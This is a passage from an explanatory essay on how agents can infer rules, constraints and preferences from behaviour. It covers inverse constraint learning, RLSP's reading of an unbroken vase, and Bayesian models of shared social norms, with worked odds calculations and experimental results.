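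Their simulations show the second problem. An agent had to take a short route across a 9-by-9 grid, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in any of eight directions. With few demonstrations, more of the inferred constraints were false, and lowering the threshold made this worse. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and several forbidden states. But it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an unconstrained agent would hardly ever have done because the goal was to the right.

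In the other experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from people crossing the empty floor, so the constraints would represent what had changed. The algorithm detected the obstacle but left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked, because the constraints it had already found made people unlikely to reach them. It also marked three squares where nothing was in the way.

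The formula is exact only if every action has a predictable result, and the demonstrations must contain no violations. If the courier cuts through the arcade once in a thousand trips, the algorithm can't infer that the arcade is prohibited. Scobee and Sastry hope to relax this requirement.

### Continuous movements

When a robot's position and movements vary continuously, constraints can't be tested one at a time. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list of candidate constraints with a neural network that gives any state and action a number, close to 1 if the move seems permitted and close to 0 if it seems forbidden.

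Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a simulated agent learns to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraints. The second step raises the network's output for the expert's moves and lowers it for the simulated agent's. Where the two behave alike, these adjustments cancel out, so the constraints end up on moves that earn high reward but that the expert doesn't make. An extra term in the training objective favours outputs close to 1, which keeps the number of constraints small.

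The method needs a simulator but not a table of transition probabilities. In the paper's illustration, an expert crosses a river by the longer of two routes because a lion is on the shorter route's bridge. The simulator has no lion, so the simulated agent takes the shorter route, and the network learns to mark that bridge as off limits without learning why.

### Ban, cost, inability or lack of opportunity

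The expert avoids the lion's bridge because he doesn't want to be eaten, not because anyone has forbidden him to cross it. An agent can have several reasons for never taking a route, and an observer who wants to learn norms has to tell them apart.

An agent may avoid a route because he dislikes it rather than because it is banned. Suppose the courier is allowed to use the arcade but dislikes it as much as two extra minutes on the road. He uses it on 3.3% of trips, and the probability that he goes ten trips in a row without it is 0.72. Ten such trips therefore favour a ban over this mild dislike by only 1.4 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 over indifference. It would take about 67 trips in a row without the arcade to reach 9 to 1 over mild dislike.

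Changing the stakes is quicker, as it was with the woman in the park. If roadworks add five minutes to every other route, the courier who mildly dislikes the arcade uses it on 83% of trips, but one who obeys a ban still never does. Liu and colleagues make the same point with an agent that avoids the shortest path.

A strong enough dislike would look like a ban, so the observer might do better to treat every constraint as a penalty and estimate its size. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) does this for constraints on actions, places and features of places.

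An agent may also never take a route because it can't. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited", and their algorithm treats the two alike. In their example, a car never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. An observer who only wants to predict that car doesn't need to distinguish the two limits. But a driver with a stronger engine can accelerate faster and must still obey the speed limit. Similarly, the courier's cargo bike may be too wide for the arcade, in which case a colleague on a narrower bike could ride through. If every courier avoids the arcade, whatever they ride, inability is a less likely explanation.

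The courier may also have been unable to use the arcade on some trips. If it was open on only four of his ten trips, the other six are not evidence about a ban. Without a ban, the probability that he would avoid the arcade on all four is 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so the odds in favour of a ban fall from 9:1 to 2.4:1.

| Why he never uses the arcade | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| Cost | He uses it when the other routes get much longer |
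| Inability | He uses it on a narrower bike |
| No opportunity | He uses it once it is open when he passes |
| Ban | None of these changes makes a difference, but he uses it on days when cycling there is allowed |

The algorithms above use none of this extra evidence. They find places that the agent avoids more than its known reward would predict, and the observer has to work out whether a rule is the reason.

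### Acts that nobody should have to perform

Arnold and colleagues object that an observer can't choose which situations a demonstrator gets into, and so may never see the right behaviour in some of them. They add that norms exist for this reason, so that people can learn that some acts are forbidden without anyone having to experience them. For instance, an artificial agent shouldn't have to find out by trial and error that stabbing people is wrong.

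Inferring constraints from omissions partly answers this, because the demonstrator never has to perform the forbidden act. In one of Arnold and colleagues' examples, an agent on a 3-by-3 grid can finish in either of two corners. The upper-left corner is easier to reach and may have the higher reward, but a norm forbids it. Arnold and colleagues write this norm in by hand, but an observer who knew the rewards and repeatedly saw the agent go to the other corner could have inferred it with Scobee and Sastry's method.

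A ban on stabbing is harder to infer, because a courier who only wants to reach the hospital quickly has no reason to stab anybody, with or without a ban. If an unconstrained courier would do it on one trip in a million, a thousand trips without a stabbing favour a ban by only 1.001 to 1. The diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed is the same kind of case. Omissions are good evidence of a ban only when the act would have helped the agent. A robot with a different goal might gain by hurting someone, and it would not have learned from the courier's trips to refrain.

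A good set of features can fill part of this gap. Suppose the courier often loses time by waiting for pedestrians when he could push through them. If the observer's features include "injures a person", his waiting is evidence of a ban on every act with that feature, including stabbing. But the observer has to supply the feature, and could wrongly choose a narrower one, such as "rides into a pedestrian".

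Arnold and colleagues are also right that an agent's omissions don't show what it should do in the situations it avoids. A courier who has knocked somebody over should stop and help. If he never knocks anybody over, no recording of him shows that duty, and a list of forbidden states doesn't include it. They propose stating norms for such cases in logic and teaching them in words.

### Where failure can no longer be avoided

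Even when an agent avoids a route because of a rule, an observer may infer a constraint that is wider than the rule. Suppose an alley leads straight to a canal, and the courier's only rule is not to ride into the water. He rides at 8 metres per second, and his brakes slow him by 2 metres per second every second, so he needs 8²/(2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop. The recordings will never show him riding towards the water at that speed with less than 16 metres to go. An observer who looks for states that he avoids will mark those states as forbidden, along with the canal.

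*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens in general. In control engineering, the failure set is the set of states in which the failure has already happened. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure, whatever it does. Here the tube includes the last 16 metres at full speed.

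Avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube provably lead to the same best behaviour. An agent that is certain never to fail can't enter the tube, since it couldn't guarantee its escape from there. The tube contains the failure set, so an agent that avoids the tube never fails. So we can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two sets the agent was trying to avoid.

They then prove that an ideal learner finds the tube. The learner compares how often an unconstrained agent and the expert visit each state s, and the classifier that best distinguishes them is

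$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is the frequency of visits. Because of its noisy choices, the unconstrained agent visits every state sometimes. The expert visits every state outside the tube sometimes and never enters the tube, so ĉ is infinite exactly there.

This proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state. But if the arcade is the only way into the yard behind it, a courier who obeys a ban on the arcade never reaches the yard, and the classifier wrongly marks the yard as forbidden too. Recordings of people doing many different tasks help cover more of the safe states, but no task would take them into a yard they can reach only by breaking the rule.

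Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car avoiding a circular obstacle while a disturbance such as wind pushed it. They used two versions of the car, one that could turn quickly and change its speed a lot, and one with less than half as much control. For each, they trained experts on about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, inferred a constraint from the demonstrations, and computed the true tube separately. The less agile car had a larger tube. For both cars, the inferred constraint resembled the tube, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse. For a very agile system, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues say that researchers often test on such systems, which may be why the difference went unnoticed.

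The difference matters when someone else uses the constraint. A courier whose brakes are twice as good needs only 8 metres to stop, but a constraint learned from the first courier makes him slow down at 16. In a crowded area, the constraint might leave him no permitted route. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that its constraints carried over to simulated agents with different bodies, but Qadri and colleagues' result means we can't rely on such transfer in general.

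Transfer in the other direction does no harm. If the courier with poor brakes learns from the one with good brakes, the constraint forbids him to be within 8 metres of the canal at full speed. To obey it with his own brakes, he has to start slowing down at 16 metres, as he would have to anyway. Qadri and colleagues claim that transfer from a moderately agile system to a less agile one also leads to excessive caution. That doesn't follow if the less agile system can do nothing that the other can't. The more agile system can then follow any course that keeps the less agile one safe, so such a course never passes through a state from which the more agile system would be bound to fail.

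Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward function. An observer who learns the tube learns the courier's rule combined with his braking limits, and would have to separate the two before passing the rule on. They suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. For the two couriers, that would reduce the forbidden distance at full speed from 16 metres to 8, which is still wider than the real rule. They also suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on how a system moves, such as "is in the water".

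### Better-paid alternatives that the agent declined

In many of these methods, the learner discovers constraints by breaking them. This is harmless in a simulator, but without one the agent has to practise in the real world, and Arnold and colleagues thought norms should make that unnecessary. Some methods avoid practice by learning from existing recordings of unsafe behaviour, which someone must first have produced.

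In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu proposed CF-KKT, a method that learns a constraint from safe demonstrations alone. It first trains a model of how the expert's actions change the state. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, randomly alters the actions in 64 ways, and uses the model to predict where each alternative would have led. For each alternative, it adds the reward along the way to an estimate of the reward the expert could still get afterwards. If the total is higher than for the expert's own actions, CF-KKT keeps the alternative as an example of forbidden behaviour.

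The justification is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the expert's behaviour is the best that the constraint allows, and some alternative earns more without breaking the constraint. The expert could then have followed that alternative and continued as well as possible from there, which would have been allowed and would have earned more. So every better-paid alternative must break the constraint at some step. (The proof assumes that the model and the estimates of future reward are exact.)

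This makes a single omission conclusive, whereas Scobee and Sastry's odds build up gradually. It also makes the method sensitive to the expert's mistakes. The courier crossed the market square on four trips when the high street would have been quicker. By this reasoning the high street must be forbidden, although he used it on the other six. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the assumptions to hold exactly, and treat the rule for keeping alternatives as an approximation.

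The other half of the method looks at the expert's own path. The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions are equations that describe the best choice under a constraint. Write c(x,u) for the constraint, which allows action u in state x when c is zero or less, and r for the reward. Leaving out the effect of present actions on later states, the conditions are

$$\nabla r = \lambda\nabla c,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad c\le 0,\qquad \lambda c=0$$

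where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the state and action. Suppose a robot earns more the faster it walks, but the expert keeps to a steady speed of 0.5. The slope of the reward isn't zero there, so λ can't be zero, and the last condition then requires c to be zero. The expert must be right at the limit. CF-KKT trains a neural network to satisfy a simplified version of these conditions on the demonstrations and to give positive values to the better-paid alternatives.

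### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT on four mazes with hidden obstacles. They divided the area where the inferred and true obstacles overlapped by the total area the two covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings but needs additional recordings that may be unsafe. A planner using CF-KKT's map was inside real obstacles 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner cut some corners and was inside obstacles up to 6% of the time.

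They also used five simulated walking robots, each with a hidden limit on, for example, its speed or foot angle. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 on which each robot broke its limit. The last two columns are for versions of CF-KKT that had only an approximate reward.

| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, exact reward | CF-KKT, reward fitted to values | CF-KKT, reward fitted to values and slopes |
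|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the exact reward, CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every robot, though the results varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues used safe data only to learn the constraint. They trained the robots' final policies on the same possibly unsafe recordings for CF-KKT as for ICSDICE, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as forbidden.

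Between 92% and 100% of the higher-reward alternatives broke the hidden limit at some point. It is less clear that comparing rewards identified them, because the random changes to the actions were very large. For the ant with limited joint speeds, every alternative that CF-KKT kept broke the limit at its first step. Zhang and colleagues compared the violation rate among the kept alternatives with the rate in the unsafe recordings, but not with the rate among the alternatives that CF-KKT discarded.

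Both halves of the method were necessary. When trained on the alternatives alone, the network ranked states well but marked every recorded step in the test data as forbidden, and the robots earned very little reward. When trained with the KKT conditions alone, it was too permissive on four of the five robots.

### When the observer doesn't know the reward

For the last two columns of the table, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward formula with a neural network trained on the true reward values. Violations rose on all five robots, and on two of them CF-KKT did worse than ICSDICE had. Training the network on the true slopes as well brought violations down again, but on three robots they remained well above the figures for the exact reward. The test shows that even small errors in a known reward can matter, because the KKT conditions depend on the reward's slope and a network can match the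 values closely while getting the slopes wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a test of an unknown reward, but an observer who didn't know the reward would have neither the values nor the slopes to train on.

An observer who knows nothing about the reward can't tell which omissions are surprising. The courier might avoid the arcade because of a ban or because he has no reason to go there. Qadri and colleagues mention a method by David Lindner and others (2024) that avoids this problem by identifying only what is safe. It starts from safe demonstrations of several tasks and accepts a policy for a new task if the policy's expected features are a mixture of those in the demonstrations. An agent that learned from the courier this way could use the high street, the market square or any mixture of the two, but it would stay out of the arcade whether or not the arcade was banned.

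## An unbroken vase: inferring preferences when no action is observed

A robot arrives at Alice's house, and she asks it to go to the purple door. A vase stands on the shortest route. The robot has no instructions about vases and no recordings of Alice, so unlike the courier's observer, it can't check which routes she avoids. It sees only the room as it is now. But Alice has been walking through this room for some time, and the vase is still unbroken. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

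Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argue that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so the state of a room is evidence about what they want. It is especially useful for inferring what should stay the same, which people tend to forget to mention.

People make such inferences easily. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of walking into a room that contains a large house of cards. You know not to knock it down, even if you have never seen one before, because somebody must have put a lot of work into it. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, propose that people do this by mentally reconstructing the behaviour that left the evidence. Children also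 readily work out what somebody did from indirect evidence, according to *What happened here?*

### Adding up the possible pasts

The algorithm of Shah and colleagues, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely. The reward of a state is a weighted sum θ·f(s) of known features, such as the number of broken vases. Alice starts in state s₋T, acts for T steps and leaves the room in state s₀, which is all the robot sees. The likelihood of that state is

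$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{s_{-T},a_{-T},\ldots,s_{-1},a_{-1}} p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where p(s₋T) is the probability of the starting state, π is the noisily rational policy for the weights θ, and P gives the transition probabilities. Each product is the probability of one history, and the sum covers every history that ends in s₀.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, with β = 1, and each minute of walking lowers her reward by 1. The direct route goes through the vase. Passing the vase on the left, or on the right over a carpet, takes one minute longer, and going through the kitchen takes two minutes longer. The robot considers two possible reward functions. In one, Alice doesn't care about the vase, and in the other she gets −3 for every crossing that ends with a broken vase in the room.

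| Possible past | Vase afterwards | Probability if she doesn't care | Probability if she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | Broken | 53% | 5% |
| Round the left | Intact | 20% | 40% |
| Round the right, over the carpet | Intact | 20% | 40% |
| Through the kitchen | Intact | 7% | 15% |
| All pasts with an intact vase | Intact | 47% | 95% |

The intact vase favours the second reward by 2 to 1, even though the robot never learns which way Alice went. After ten crossings, the vase would have a 94% chance of being intact if Alice cares about it and about a 1 in 2,000 chance if she doesn't, so the odds would rise to about 2,000 to 1.

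With many features there are too many rewards to compare one by one, so RLSP adjusts the weights in small steps. When every action has a predictable result, each step depends on the difference between the average features of histories that end in the observed state and the average features of everything Alice might have done under the current weights. If RLSP starts from the reward of someone who doesn't care about the vase, 53% of all histories contain a broken vase, but none of those that end in the observed state do, so RLSP lowers the reward for broken vases.

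It also raises the reward for walking on carpet, because 42% of the matching histories cross the carpet, compared with only 20% of all histories. This is a mistake, since Alice is indifferent to carpets. The difference shrinks to 2 percentage points by the time the penalty for a broken vase reaches 3. Shah and colleagues saw the same mistake in their own vase room, where RLSP inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets because the usual paths to her door crossed them.

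The observation sets no upper limit on the penalty for breaking the vase, because a larger penalty always makes an intact vase more likely. RLSP therefore uses a prior that favours small weights.

### Tests in small worlds

The inferred reward is not enough to act on because it strongly favours leaving everything as it is, which Shah calls a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. Shah and colleagues therefore had the robot maximise a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward Alice specified, tuning the weight λ separately for each method.

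"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares RLSP with three alternatives. The first follows the specified reward alone. The second adds a penalty for any change in the features. The third, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

The tests used small grid worlds, and the robot knew where Alice had started. One world was the room with the vase. Another added a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. In the apple world, the specified reward is zero, and the only hint of a task is that a basket that was empty when Alice began now holds two apples. In the battery world, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, and one of the two spare batteries is gone. This world has an easy version, which rewards the robot for keeping the train running, and a hard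 version, which omits that reward. In the last world, the vase is far from Alice's route but on the robot's.

| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
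| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the train immediately to keep it in the same place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, which changes regardless of what Alice wants. In the battery world, it inferred that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around. She had only used one up, but a dislike of batteries would also explain why it was missing. The error did no harm here, but a robot with other tasks might start throwing batteries away.

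These results show that the idea can work, but they provide little evidence about how often it would. Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to display the method's properties, and they gave the method the relevant features and an exact model of how each world works.

When the two rewards conflict, adding them is a crude solution. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward favours leaving it that way, but she may tell the robot to clean it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, say that the robot should ideally notice such conflicts and ask her about them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose an algorithm that, when two learned rewards conflict, produces a less certain estimate covering a wider range of rewards. They tested it in a toy environment.

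### Where Alice started and how long she was there

The robot using RLSP broke the far-away vase because Alice, starting from the known corner, had no reason to go near it. When Shah and colleagues had the robot treat every starting state as equally likely, it avoided the vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase was evidence that she preferred not to break it.

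The same change weakened the penalty in the original vase room, because from many starting points Alice could never have broken anything. It also removed the spurious preference for carpets. RLSP solved all the worlds this way, but its success with the far-away vase is partly luck. If Alice started in the corner, the intact vase is no evidence that she cares about it, and the robot reached the right answer from a false belief about where she started.

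The time span that the robot assumes matters more. If it assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, it learns little, because those actions could have served many goals. If it assumes too long a span, it still learns what to avoid, because the vase seems to have survived for longer, but it gets worse at inferring tasks. For example, somebody who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't care much about apples. In the battery world, a span of 100 steps implies that Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any reward explains that delay.

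Shah and colleagues found that with a wrong time span the robot did no worse than if it had followed the specified reward alone. They conclude that RLSP doesn't hurt in such cases. That may not hold elsewhere, because assuming too long a span also makes the robot overconfident. In the example with four routes, a robot that assumes ten crossings when there was only one will put the odds that Alice cares about the vase at 2,000 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. This is harmless if she does care. If she doesn't, the robot may put great effort into protecting a vase that survived by chance.

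### Learned models and simulated robots

The original algorithm has to go through every state, which is impossible for a robot whose joints move continuously. Deep RLSP, introduced in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), therefore samples likely pasts instead of summing over all of them. It trains one neural network to guess the action that led to a given state and another to guess the state before that action. Alternating between the two produces a history that runs backwards from the observed state. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the beginning of that history, using the policy for the current reward. It raises the reward for features more common in the backward histories and lowers it for those more common in the forward ones.

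Deep RLSP also learns the features, by training a network to compress states recorded while a simulated robot moved at random. It can't learn them from the observed state alone, because one state contains too little information. Features learned that way might lead to a reward for being in exactly that state and nothing else. The histories start at one step and grow to at most about ten, since errors in the backward models build up.

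Lindner and colleagues trained simulated robots on a known reward, took single states from their behaviour and gave these to Deep RLSP. They compared it with AverageFeatures, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling the observed state, and with GAIL, an imitation method that was also given the action taken and the next state. The table shows the true reward each method earned when given one example, averaged over three runs.

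| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

AverageFeatures beat Deep RLSP on three of the four tasks, so running did not depend on simulating the past. Unlike a snapshot of a room, a single state of a running cheetah shows that it is running, because the state includes the speed of each joint.

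Simulating the past did seem to help with less obvious skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over, while AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match a jumping skill closely. Lindner and colleagues judged these results from videos because their attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive. They also tested Deep RLSP on the original grids with the features supplied, and it succeeded wherever exact RLSP had. They did not test whether it can learn to protect a vase when it has to find the features itself. They also report that the backward models were hard to train.

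Robots that tidy up also infer preferences from a scene, without simulating how it came about. *ConSOR* (2023) describes a network that infers from a partly arranged scene which objects the user would group together. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) combines the present arrangement with earlier observations of the user putting things away. But an arrangement can have several reasons. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) distinguishes four, including habit and whether objects are related in meaning. A mug may be by the sink because its owner likes it there or because she usually puts it down there.

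### Accidents, neglect and things nobody could change

RLSP attributes to Alice's choices anything that its model of the world doesn't explain. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase gathers dust under most rewards Alice might have, so a dusty vase is no sign that she likes dust. A robot whose model didn't include dust settling by itself would wrongly infer that she does.

Accidents cause the same error. Suppose a letter is lying on the floor, and putting it there would have taken Alice an effort of 1. She would put it there 27% of the time if she didn't care where it was, and 88% of the time if having it there were worth 3 to her. The letter is therefore 3.3 times as likely to be on the floor if she wants it there. But if a draught blows it down half the time anyway, the probabilities are 63% and 94%, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

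Neglect is harder to recognise, because the robot needs to know how much of a burden acting would have been. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. If he wants a clean room, it might add 3 to his reward, and the robot might assume that the burden of cleaning subtracts 1. He would then leave the room messy only 12% of the time if he wanted it clean, compared with 73% if he didn't care, so the mess favours indifference by 6 to 1. If cleaning really subtracts 5 this week, the figures are 88% and 99%, and the mess is almost no evidence of indifference.

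Like the courier who stops for coffee, Alice may choose her route for reasons the robot doesn't know. If she usually goes through the kitchen for a glass of water, the intact vase is only weak evidence that she cares about it.

RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan. A robot that arrives while she is baking might infer that she wants flour on the worktop. Alice may also still be learning how to get what she wants, and a single snapshot doesn't show whether she is. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study observers who watch somebody learn. They prove that some methods can recover the reward under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, but that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

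If several people use the room, its state is a compromise between them, but both versions of RLSP assume that one person produced it. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling people who have different tasks but all want to keep certain things intact. MOCI later did something similar with recorded routes.

Some preferences leave no trace because nobody had to act on them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but didn't put there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

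Finally, as with the fence round the lawn, the inference fails if Alice had no choice. A piano that is too heavy for her to move will stay in the room whether or not she wants it there. A robot that thinks she could have pushed it out will infer that she wants it there. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* discusses this kind of error about a person's options more generally.

More observation of the same kind wouldn't show the robot whether Alice wants the piano. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same observations but call for different actions, any method based on those observations will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. If Alice asks the robot to clear out everything she doesn't want, it should keep the piano in the world where she wants it and remove it in the other.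 Alice could tell the robot which world it is in.

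## A newcomer to a community: inferring shared rules from what members avoid

A newcomer to a college doesn't know its rules, but she can watch many people. Over a few days she watches a student walking to the library, a cook walking to the kitchen and a porter walking to the gate. All three could save time by crossing the courtyard lawn, but each makes ten trips without stepping on the grass. Any one of them might dislike walking on grass, like the woman in the park, but it would be a coincidence if all three did.

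Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, build a model on this contrast. Each person has desires of her own, while a norm constrains everyone in the same setting. Let N be 1 if the norm exists and 0 if it doesn't, Dᵢ person i's desire and Aᵢ what she does. In the simplest version,

$$P(A_1,\ldots,A_n\mid N)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\,\sum_{D_i}P(D_i)\,P(A_i\mid D_i,N)$$

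Each person's desire is averaged out separately, but N is the same for everybody.

Suppose that one person in five dislikes grass enough never to cross it, and the others cross it on half their trips if there is no rule. Assume for now that everybody obeys the rule if there is one. Without a rule, the probability that one person makes ten trips without crossing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.201, so her trips favour a rule by 5 to 1. Twenty more such trips by the same person would add almost nothing, because a dislike of grass explains thirty trips as well as ten. But if three people each make ten trips without crossing, the probability without a rule is 0.201³ = 0.008, and the evidence favours a rule by 124 to 1. A newcomer who initially gave the rule a probability of 5% would raise it to 21% after thirty trips by one person, and to 87% after ten trips by each of three.

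This calculation assumes that people's tastes are independent. A waterlogged lawn would keep everyone off it, so if the newcomer initially thinks wet ground and a rule are equally likely explanations, she will still think so after watching thirty trips. To distinguish them, she would have to watch on a dry day. The different destinations help because they rule out other common causes, such as a noticeboard that everyone on the way to the library stops to read.

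Tan and Ong compared their model with the judgements of 200 people in the United States. In one story, someone leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and another person either asks them to return it or says nothing. In the other, someone drops paper in the street while another person watches. Participants thought a norm less likely after seeing the violation and more likely again after a reproach, as the model predicts. The correlation between predicted and actual judgements, averaged over the two stories, was 0.94 for a version of the model in which norms influence both desires and actions.

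The evidence that people need the idea of a norm is weaker in the tray story than in the litter story. A version of the model with desires but no norms matched the full model in the tray story, at 0.94, but scored 0.77 against the full model's 0.93 in the litter story. Many participants were also certain from the start that the norms existed, so the observations could add little to their confidence.

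### Adding rules to a Markov game

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, give the same assumption to simulated agents. Their norm-augmented Markov game is a Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about which norms everybody follows nearly all the time, and pays a cost for breaking a norm it believes in. A norm ν is a function of an agent's history h, equal to 1 if the agent has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise. Agent i's reward becomes

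$$R'_i = R_i-\sum_{\nu}P_i(\nu\mid h)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

where Rᵢ is its private reward, Pᵢ(ν|h) is the probability it gives to the norm, and Cᵢ(ν) is the cost of a violation. Breaking a norm that the agent only half believes in therefore costs it half as much.

In Oldenburg and Tan's test world, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as a river gets dirty. Every agent has a territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". A prohibition consists of a kind of action and a forbidden result. For example, an agent may not move to a cell that holds an apple and belongs to somebody else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The researchers generated 68 candidate rules, 31 prohibitions and 37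 obligations.

Agents plan in two modes. Normally, an agent maximises its private reward minus the penalties for breaking prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting apples and looks for the most efficient way to fulfil it, still avoiding forbidden actions. It meets multiple obligations in the order they arose. An agent that is unsure of the rules can obey every rule it considers at least 95% likely, or it can draw a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obey those for 10 or 15 steps, and draw again.

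An agent learns the rules by watching what the others do and updating the probability of each rule separately. It works out what each action would be worth to another agent if that rule were the only one, then applies the formula for noisily rational choice with β = 1. Suppose an agent stands next to an apple on somebody else's land and can take it or leave it. Ignoring what happens later, taking the apple is worth 1 without a rule and 0 with one, because Oldenburg and Tan set the penalty for breaking a prohibition at 1. An agent without the rule leaves the apple 27% of the time, and one that knows the rule leaves it 50% of the time. Each apple left alone multiplies the odds of a rule by 1.86, and each apple taken divides them by 1.46. Every rule starts with a probability of 5%, and ten apples left alone raise it above 95%.

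The learner assumes that the other members know the rules for certain. This is often false, but the learner then doesn't have to infer what each member believes.

### How fast the newcomer learned, and what it got wrong

In the first experiment, one learner spent 300 steps among three experienced agents who followed two prohibitions and three obligations. Over 13 runs, it learned 83% of these norms on average. Oldenburg and Tan point out that methods which learn norms by trial and error, without a model of the world, need millions of steps.

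However, only 32% of the rules it adopted were rules that the others followed. When the experienced agents had just one norm, the figure was 6%. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty also cleans it whenever it is more than 40% dirty, and a learner that tests each rule separately counts the same evidence for both. Others were accidents. The cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone moving about when it was more than 55% dirty and inferred that moving was then forbidden.

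The learner also missed an obligation. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, but this meant running after the cleaner, and the farmer often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the duty, and its average confidence that the duty existed ended at 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a better learner would distinguish failing to meet a duty from not having one.

With all five norms in force, the group earned more and fewer apple fields dried up. The cleaning duties accounted for much of the improvement, while the ban on picking apples where few were left had little effect.

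### What a single act or violation shows

How much one violation should count against a rule depends on how often the newcomer expects people to break rules. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, make this an explicit number. With probability c, a member of the community considers only plans that obey the rule. Otherwise she chooses from all her plans as if there were no rule. Let b be the probability that a free choice happens to comply. Then the odds of a rule, compared with no rules at all, change by

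$$\frac{c}{b}+1-c \;\text{ if she complies,}\qquad 1-c \;\text{ if she doesn't.}$$

In Tan and Ong's two stories, suppose that without any rule people would return their trays 20% of the time and hold on to their litter 90% of the time.

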